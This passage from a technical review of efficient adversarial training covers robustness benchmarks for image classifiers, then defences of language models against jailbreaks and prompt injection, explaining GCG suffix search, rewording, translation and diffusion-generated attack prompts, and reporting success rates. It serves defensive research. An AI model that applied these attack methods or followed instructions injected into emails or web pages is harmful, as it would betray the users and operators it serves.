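| Random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 18.81% ± 0.21 | 19,270 |

On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD was the most robust and took nearly two hours. LIET took 43 minutes and scored 0.50 points lower. That gap is only 50 of the 10,000 test images, but it is more than three times either method's standard deviation, so it is probably real. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI are too close together to rank. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of the random start designed to make training converge more smoothly, was the fastest method. It scored 1.35 points below LIET, a gap well outside the spread, and 0.87 points above N-FGSM, a less certain gap because it is only about twice the spread.

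On Tiny ImageNet, LIET led averaged PGD by 0.11 points. That is less than PGD's standard deviation, so the two are tied, but LIET took 40% as long. GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD and was 1.9 points less robust, a difference far larger than the spread.

On CIFAR-10, free training did as well as PGD without averaging and took 28% of the time. But N-FGSM took about as long as free training and was 3.4 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 points more robust on Tiny ImageNet.

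### What the spread between seeds reveals

Most methods varied by less than half a point between runs on CIFAR-10, but the standard deviation was 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start and 25.27 for ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss. Spreads this large suggest that only some runs collapsed. ELLE's figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so its average of 32% would be far from the result of any single run.

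The same arithmetic applied to ELLE's results under 50-step PGD gives an accuracy of about 37% for the failed run. If this estimate is right, PGD missed most of the drop in robustness that AutoAttack found. Pan and Yao chose the checkpoint using ten-step PGD, which gives about 47%, so the failed model would have seemed robust when they selected it.

For the random start, the figures fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%. A collapsed run can still score well above zero because checkpoint selection can pick one from before the collapse. A small standard deviation can mean that every run failed in the same way. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of only 0.30, but when Pan retrained it with three seeds under the benchmark's rules, every run collapsed at epochs 19 to 21.

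Weight averaging also hides some collapses. In the benchmark's published training curves, Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. In seven of them, the averaged weights stayed robust to the end of training. On CIFAR-100, however, the averaged weights also collapsed in all nine runs he could check.

Pan and Yao's Tiny ImageNet results do not include N-AAER, an unstable method that adds a penalty to N-FGSM for adversarial examples with a lower loss than the original image. Pan later reported N-AAER's score from the benchmark's released results as 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, so at least one run must have failed.

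Three runs are also too few to show that a method is safe, because a method that collapses in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of completing three runs without a collapse.

### Memory as a second limit

For most methods, a larger dataset lengthens training but doesn't increase memory use on the graphics card, because the card holds only the network and one batch at a time. These methods needed about 4.6 GB on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB and a related method, FGSM-MEP-CS, needed 21.21 GB, because both store information about every training image.

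*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FGSM-PGI, which replaces the random start with a change saved from earlier training, so that its single step starts from a change that is already damaging. The paper compared three kinds of saved change on CIFAR-10. Starting from the previous batch's changes, which belong to other images, gave 47.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Starting from the same image's change in the previous epoch gave 47.9%, and combining the gradient signs from all its earlier epochs gave 49.0%. All three took 73 minutes, so the extra storage raised accuracy by 1.5 points without any extra gradient evaluations.

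One stored change has a number for every colour value of every pixel. At 32-bit precision, each number takes four bytes:

Tiny ImageNet: 100,000 × 64 × 64 × 3 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.9 GB

ImageNet: 1,280,000 × 224 × 224 × 3 × 4 bytes ≈ 770 GB

The best version of FGSM-PGI keeps two such arrays, one for the starting change and one for the accumulated gradient signs. Together they take 9.8 GB for Tiny ImageNet and 1.5 TB for ImageNet, which is far more than a graphics card can hold. FGSM-PGI's measured memory use on Tiny ImageNet is 14 GB higher than N-FGSM's, more than the two arrays account for, so the program probably holds another copy.

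A developer could shrink an ImageNet array to 193 GB by storing each value in one byte, which is enough to record whole brightness levels from −8 to 8. The array could also stay in main memory or on disk, since a batch of 128 images uses only 77 MB of it at 32-bit precision. Moving data to and from the card would then add time to every step.

Pan and colleagues found a simpler solution, which is to share stored changes between images. Training randomly crops and flips the images, so a stored change is rarely applied to exactly the same image twice. In their tests, the stored changes worked about equally well on an image and on its cropped and flipped versions, so similar images might be able to share one. They tried a single change for the whole dataset, one per class, and a fixed number of changes that a small network assigns to images according to their features.

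In the 2024 tests on Tiny ImageNet, sharing also improved robustness, from 17.6% with FGSM-PGI to between 18.1% and 18.6%. The benchmark found the reverse, with the three sharing methods scoring 18.9% to 19.2% and FGSM-PGI scoring 19.55%. Sharing lowered robustness by at most 0.65 points and saved 14 GB. On ImageNet, storing one perturbation for each of the 1,000 classes would take only 0.6 GB.

### Do single-step methods match PGD?

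Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Whether this is true depends on which of their two PGD results one uses. They write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list both a plain PGD entry and one with weight averaging. The two differ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, so the plain entry presumably has no averaging.

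Fifteen of the 19 fast methods scored higher than plain PGD on CIFAR-10, although free training did so by only 0.01 points. None scored higher than averaged PGD on either CIFAR dataset, and only LIET did on Tiny ImageNet, by less than the spread. Since the fast methods use averaging, averaged PGD is the fair comparison. The best fast methods nearly match or tie with it and take roughly 40% as long.

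The ranking also depends on the attack used for testing. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET led averaged PGD by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trailed it by half a point under AutoAttack.

Comparing methods at equal epochs also favours the fast ones on efficiency. In the time LIET needs for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, PGD could train for 37. Wong and colleagues' experiments showed that shorter schedules account for much of the saving in fast training, so a 37-epoch PGD run might lose little robustness, but Pan and Yao did not test this.

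Using the same rules also doesn't mean that every method is equally well tuned. NuAT, which uses a measure called the nuclear norm to penalise differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, did very badly on the harder datasets. Pan later found that a similar penalty made his own method fail on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at the weight that suited CIFAR-10, and that lowering the weight fixed the problem. NuAT's low scores may therefore be due to a poor setting. Pan and Yao developed LIET and the three methods with shared changes, so they probably knew better how to tune these than the others.

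The largest gap in the evidence is scale, because the benchmark includes neither ImageNet nor large networks, which can be more prone to collapse. ImageNet's training set has 157 times as many pixels as Tiny ImageNet's. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, one PGD run on the same hardware would take 52 days and one LIET run 21 days. Networks designed for ImageNet shrink the image in their early layers, so the actual times would be shorter, but three runs of each of 21 methods would still take a lot of computation.

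### Other comparisons from 2026

*SORA*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Sharif University of Technology, reports a broader comparison, covering six datasets and several network designs. The researchers describe their tests as more diverse than the FastAT Benchmark's. They also propose their own method, SORA, which adjusts the step size to the estimated curvature of the loss. These are the paper's accuracies under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18 and a limit of 8 levels. PathMNIST is a set of medical images of tissue.

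| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 50.7% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| NuAT | 45.9% | 10.4% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| Free | 42.2% | 31.6% |
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.4% |

On CIFAR-10, most fast methods were two to four points behind ten-step PGD, much as in the benchmark. On PathMNIST, the best of them was 15 points behind, and several that had worked well on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Two-step PGD beat them all there with only one more gradient evaluation per image, three instead of two. The gap was much smaller on TissueMNIST, another medical image set, where N-FGSM came within half a point of ten-step PGD. The comparison does not include LIET or FGSM-PGI, so it does not show whether the benchmark's strongest methods would have avoided collapse on PathMNIST.

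Small changes to the network also affected the results. NuAT's 45.9% on CIFAR-10 fell to 18.6% with a ResNet-18 (standard deviation 19 points) and to 7.1% with the larger WideResNet-28. In the benchmark, however, NuAT reached 50.1% with a ResNet-18 and hardly varied. A ranking from one network and one set of training rules may not apply to another.

The same researchers also trained models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SORA reached 18.6% and N-FGSM 15.5%, but both figures come from single runs, and there is no PGD result to compare them with.

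Zhao and colleagues report that their single-step method was more robust than two multi-step methods on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computation. They measured robustness with ten-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

The best evidence that a single-step method can overtake PGD comes from Pan's November study, which follows the benchmark's rules. His method, which adds the weight resets to two penalties on the difference between outputs for original and attacked images, takes about half as long as PGD:

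| Dataset | PGD, averaged | Pan's method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 50.45% ± 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 27.15% ± 0.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 20.47% ± 0.11 |

Pan's method and PGD tie on CIFAR-10. Pan's method leads by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100, which is small compared with PGD's spread, and by 0.70 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is well outside it. But Pan tuned the strength of his penalties separately for each dataset, and for CIFAR-100 he chose the values that scored best under AutoAttack. He took the PGD results from the benchmark without retuning PGD. PGD might also improve with the same penalties, so the result does not show that one attack step is as good as several.

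## Language models: discrete search and its continuous substitutes

An attack on an image or a jet can change every input value slightly. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens or add new ones.

Attacks on language models usually aim for a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attack works, and a lower rate means a more robust model.

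### Why a gradient is not enough

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The loss is a smooth function of those numbers, so a backward pass gives its gradient g with respect to each embedding. The attacker can then estimate the effect of replacing one token with another:

change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · g

This is the linear approximation behind FGSM. It works for FGSM because each pixel changes very little, but the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart, which makes the estimate poor. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, and has to run the model on each one to find out which work.

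Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a short adversarial suffix to add to the prompt. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, so a ten-token suffix allows about 1.28 million single replacements. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tests a random sample of them, and keeps the best.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the computation in a GCG step with 128 candidates. Testing the candidates takes 128 forward passes, and computing the gradient takes the equivalent of about three more, for a total of about 131. This equals about 44 gradient evaluations, while a PGD step takes one.

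Attacking 20,000 training examples with 20 GCG steps each would therefore take about 17.5 million gradient evaluations per epoch, compared with 20,000 for ordinary training. The steps for each example must run in sequence, though the candidates within a step can run in parallel.

### R2D2 and its pool of attacks

In *HarmBench* (2024), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made the first large attempt to train on such attacks. They reported that GCG took about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one test case (a harmful request with its attack suffix) for a model with 7 billion weights.

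Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 test cases. Before each weight update, it takes eight of them, improves each with five more GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts 20% of the pool. The pool that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 also avoided rerunning the attack on every example, but it replaced old examples, while R2D2 keeps improving them.

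Over 2,000 updates, this comes to 80,000 GCG steps, and each test case gets about 49 steps before it is restarted. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running the full 20-minute search on eight test cases before every update would have taken more than 5,300 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded on about 6% of requests against the model trained this way and about 30% against the next most robust model in the study. The resulting model was much less robust to attacks that reword the request in ordinary language, which R2D2 had not used in training.

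*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) reran a later version of R2D2 on language models converted into text classifiers. Each round attacks 200 examples, adds the successful attacks to a stored pool, and makes 200 weight updates on a mixture of attacked and unchanged text. The search takes 11 GCG steps per example in the first round and three more in each later round.

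For Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds took 17,000 GCG steps, or about 740,000 gradient evaluations, while the weight updates used only 4,000 examples. He and colleagues report that updating the weights took less than 3% of the total computation for every model they trained, so the search accounted for nearly all of the computation.

### Changing the embeddings instead of the tokens

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) avoids the discrete search by running PGD on the embeddings, a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). A changed embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type the attack, but the model can still be trained on it.

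Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write out the objective. Let E(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request x. The attack looks for the most damaging change δ:

maximise log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ) over δ, subject to: the change to each token's embedding has length at most ε

The weight update then minimises the sum of two terms:

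α · average of [ log p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ) − log p(safe reply | E(x) + δ) ]

− average of [ log p(good answer | ordinary request) ]

The first term makes the model more likely to give the safe reply, even under attack. The second keeps it answering ordinary requests. Without the second term, a model that refused everything would score well. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

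According to Xhonneux and colleagues, each R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes because it tests 512 candidates per step. That equals about 860 gradient evaluations, 86 times as many as ten steps of PGD.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation of why training a model to resist changes to its embeddings, which no user can type in, should also help it resist changes to the text itself. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error under attack. This bound falls as the radius ε used in training grows. It is also lower when the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into embeddings, stretches no direction too much or too little. The proof covers only the simplified model, but when they added a penalty for uneven stretching to CAT, they found a better balance between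 robustness and usefulness on six real language models.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's internal activations instead. Stephen Casper et al. and Abhay Sheshadri et al. each developed versions of it in 2024. The attack again uses PGD, here to find the most damaging change to add to the output of one of the model's layers. Changes at this depth can represent differences in meaning that are hard to produce by nudging single tokens.

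He and colleagues compared these methods on IMDB, film reviews that the model must label positive or negative. The table gives the success rate of GCG and the computation per training step, in trillions of operations. The last row is their own version of LAT, which uses less computation.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
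| R2D2 | 58%; 3,750 | 35%; 331 | 19%; 162 |
| CAT | 8%; 185 | 35%; 76 | 19%; 32 |
| LAT | 2%; 167 | 10%; 66 | 14%; 29 |
| Cheaper LAT | 15%; 140 | 26%; 39 | 33%; 20 |

CAT was at least as robust as R2D2 on all three models, and LAT was more robust than both. On the two smaller models, R2D2 took four to six times as much computation as CAT or LAT. On Llama it took over 20 times as much, which is hard to explain. R2D2 took 23 times as much computation on Llama as on Pythia, although Llama has less than six times as many weights.

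The comparison probably overstates the robustness of all the methods, because the test attack ran for only ten GCG steps, fewer than R2D2's training attack. It should also favour R2D2, whose training attacks used examples from the same set of 100 as the tests. That makes R2D2's poor result on IMDB more convincing.

The ranking reversed on PasswordMatch, a task in which the model decides whether two passwords are the same. GCG succeeded against Pythia on 88% of inputs after LAT and only 4% after R2D2. These inputs have 12 to 20 tokens and the attack adds ten, so the suffix makes up a large part of the text. He and colleagues conclude that robustness to changes inside the model carries over poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. The shared examples may account for some of R2D2's lead, but probably not for all 84 percentage points.

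CAT also works against jailbreaks of chat models. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the published CAT version of Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. Four kinds of attack succeeded 5.0% of the time on average, compared with 85.6% for the original model. GCG remained the strongest attack, with a 15% success rate.

Results vary between models and objectives. CAPO, a related method that doesn't need a set of ordinary requests, left the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B at 44.1%. Zhang and colleagues lowered this to 20.6% by weighting the highest-loss examples more heavily in training. The reweighting doesn't change the attack and adds little computation.

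### Mixed attacks, short suffixes and smaller models

MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and colleagues presented in 2025, combines discrete and continuous attacks. It rewrites some harmful requests as text, then applies a continuous attack to the embeddings of the result, so the continuous search covers the area around several wordings instead of one. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, at least one attack succeeded on less than 20% of requests with MixAT, compared with more than 50% with earlier defences. Training took about as long as with purely continuous methods.

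Another way to save computation is to keep the discrete search but look for shorter suffixes. According to a 2025 theory by Shaopeng Fu and colleagues, protecting a model against suffixes of M tokens requires training only on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M. If 10 tokens were enough for an attack of 100, then 20 would be enough for one of 400. In their experiments, training on 20-token suffixes also gave some protection against suffixes of up to 120 tokens.

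Shortening the suffix to the square root of its length reduces the computation per GCG step by a smaller factor, because each forward pass also has to process the request. With a request of 80 tokens, cutting the suffix from 100 tokens to 10 halves the total length, from 180 to 90, and roughly halves the computation. A shorter suffix also has fewer positions to search. But each step still needs 128 or more candidates, so GCG takes more computation than PGD even with a short suffix.

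He and colleagues reduced the computation in LAT, where eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the total. They run the attack on a smaller copy of the model, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. To make the copy, they remove 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of its weights. They keep the neurons with the largest products of activation and gradient, since these have the most influence on the loss.

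On Pythia, this cut the computation per step by about 20% and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% of the neurons raised the success rate to 89%. Attacks on such a reduced copy no longer worked on the full model, so training on them did little to make it more robust. The choice of neurons mattered just as much, since GCG succeeded on 95% of inputs when a random 25% were removed.

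They also reduced the computation needed for the weight update by freezing the model and training only a small correction to the activations at one layer, restricted to 64 directions. The correction has about 0.01% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. Together, the two changes cut LAT's computation by 29.6% on average and its peak memory by 57% to 74%.

The table shows the loss of robustness. On Llama, GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% for a saving of 16%, so full LAT is the better choice there unless memory is the limit. Replacing the discrete search with a continuous one saved far more computation than any later refinement of the continuous attack.

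### Prompt injection: a test the substitutes failed

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. Defending against prompt injection differs from refusing harmful requests, because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. The model has to ignore it because of where it appears.

In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues tried continuous adversarial training for this problem in *SecPO*. They added ten trainable embeddings to each injected instruction and optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow the instruction. They tried scattering the embeddings through the instruction, placing them between sentences, and placing them at the end. The table gives the success rate of a fixed set of text attacks and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge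 and reasoning.

| Attack used in training | Success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Scattered, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Scattered, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| At the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| At the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six continuous versions did better than training on fixed text, which needs no search. More steps lowered the attack success rate but also damaged the model's general ability.

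The test used only fixed attacks, which weakens this evidence against continuous training. The model trained on fixed text did very well against those attacks, but attacks adapted to it succeeded on 85% to 95% of inputs. Chen and colleagues do not report how the continuous versions performed against adaptive attacks, where there was the most room for improvement.

The set-up also differed from that of the favourable studies. CAT changes the embeddings of the whole harmful request, while this attack optimised only ten added embeddings. In the jailbreak studies, the model learns to refuse a kind of content, and a continuous attack can explore many versions of that content. Against prompt injection, the model has to learn to separate trusted from untrusted text, but with ten unusual embeddings it may learn to recognise those embeddings instead.

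The training objective was different too. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a good reply to a bad one while keeping it close to a reference model. Here the reference was the undefended model, which follows injected instructions, so the objective partly worked against the defence. Their own objective, SecPO, corrects this:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ p(good | attacked) / p₀(good | clean) ] − β · log[ p(bad | attacked) / p₀(bad | clean) ] )

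Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the undefended model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. DPO uses the attacked input in all four places. SecPO instead gives the undefended model the clean input, so the reference is its behaviour without an attack. They did not report combining SecPO with the continuous attack.

### Searching with another language model

For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues returned to searching over text, with a second language model as the attacker. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker proposes eight injections for each training example, a third model scores how well each one works, and the attacker uses the scores to write better ones. Training then uses the best of the 240 injections.

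With 19,157 examples, that comes to about 4.6 million replies from the model in training. The run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the other two models, which ran on a commercial service. Chen and colleagues had rejected gradient-based attacks as too slow, since the fastest take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking every example once would take 319 GPU-hours, not much more than the 288 their run took. The advantages of their search are that it leaves much of the computation to an outside service, runs easily in parallel, and produces readable attacks like those a real attacker would use.

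They also reused the finished attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without running a new search. Training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. The table gives success rates for three attacks that were not used to train either model. The two search attacks, Genetic and TAP, had up to 800 attempts per input, and PISmith, a learned attacker, had ten.

| Model and training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
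|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed text, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama, new attacks, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, new attacks, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, fixed text, DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, stored attacks, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, stored attacks, SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

It is surprising that the stored attacks worked so well, because adversarial images made for another network barely affected Mądry and colleagues' robust model. Injections in plain English seem to exploit weaknesses that many language models share. Chen and colleagues did not run a new search against Qwen, so the table doesn't show how much robustness they lost by using stored attacks. With DPO, the stored attacks left the Genetic attack successful on 60.9% of inputs, so much of the final result came from the better objective.

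The training examples were ordinary instructions, but the training also protected agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, an attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 8.8% of 80 test cases, compared with 78.8% for the version trained on fixed text. Average scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed.

### Coverage of the data

In February 2026, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that researchers had concentrated on the wrong problem. Language models trained with strong attacks can still fail when someone translates a harmful request into another language or puts it in the past tense. Such prompts are ordinary sentences of a kind missing from the training data, and they need no optimisation against a particular model.

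Hu and colleagues divide the error of adversarial training into a part that comes from failing to find the worst change near each training prompt and a part that comes from having too few kinds of prompt. A stronger attack reduces the first part but has little effect on the second.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, so it can start from a harmful reply and produce prompts that might lead to it. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 for each behaviour that worked best on the undefended model, and ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts. The sampling happens once, before training.

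They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M and the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts is ε, then the average loss over generated prompts is within 2Mε of the average over real ones. But ε is very hard to measure, because nobody knows all the harmful requests people might make.

These are the success rates on Llama3-8B for 100 harmful requests. PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and Best-of-N tries many random variations. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks worked, one of which is repeating the original request.

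| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT has a large advantage against only one attack, which uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. Against the other attacks, MixAT did about as well or better. The test therefore favours DAT, but it also exposes a serious weakness in the earlier methods. The diffusion prompts were readable, worked across several models, and broke MixAT on 77% of requests.

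Two further experiments support the argument about coverage. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 best gave a success rate of 61%, so more data helped only if it included prompts that led to harmful replies.

The inner attack is still necessary. When a model was trained on diffusion prompts without it, Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. Coverage was the larger problem for models that already had CAT or MixAT training, but a model without such training needs both the diffusion prompts and the inner attack. Like CAT, DAT also makes models refuse too often. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, both methods lowered Llama's score from 66.0% to 46.4%.

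### Learned attackers

GCG and the searches that use a second language model start from scratch for every input. A learned attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write successful attacks. Most of the computation goes into training it, and afterwards it can produce an attack for a new input in a few attempts.

Chen and colleagues trained PISmith, the learned attacker in their tests, on 100 examples for ten epochs with 15 attempts each time, a total of 15,000 attempts. A search with 800 attempts per input uses that many on about 19 inputs. With only ten attempts per input, PISmith then broke the Llama model trained on fixed text on 95.1% of inputs, more than either search did. It was less effective than the searches against the SecPO version, succeeding on only 7.0% of inputs while they reached about 12%.

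Using one such attacker throughout training would cut the attempts needed to attack all 19,157 examples from 4.6 million to about 207,000, including its own training, but only if it stayed effective as the model learned to resist it. Chen and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each model they tested. Their Llama run made about 75 weight updates. Training a new attacker before each update would take 1.1 million attempts in all, which is still fewer than the search used, but the attacker's weights also need updating, and the 75 training runs would have to happen one after another.

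Developers can avoid restarting by training the attacker and defender together, so that the attacker keeps adapting. *MAGIC* (2026) does this for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues consider the approach almost infeasible outside the large AI companies because reinforcement learning takes so much computation. Published results are also mixed. Chen and colleagues note that ARLAS, a 2025 method that trains an agent against a learned attacker, gained only about 1% on AgentDojo, even against fixed attacks.

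The large companies do use learned attackers. In December 2025, OpenAI described training one with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. It then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks this method found, and released that version to users. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) extends the idea to self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. Chen and colleagues write that training recipes at this scale remain proprietary, so outside researchers cannot compare their compute use and robustness with those of the open methods.
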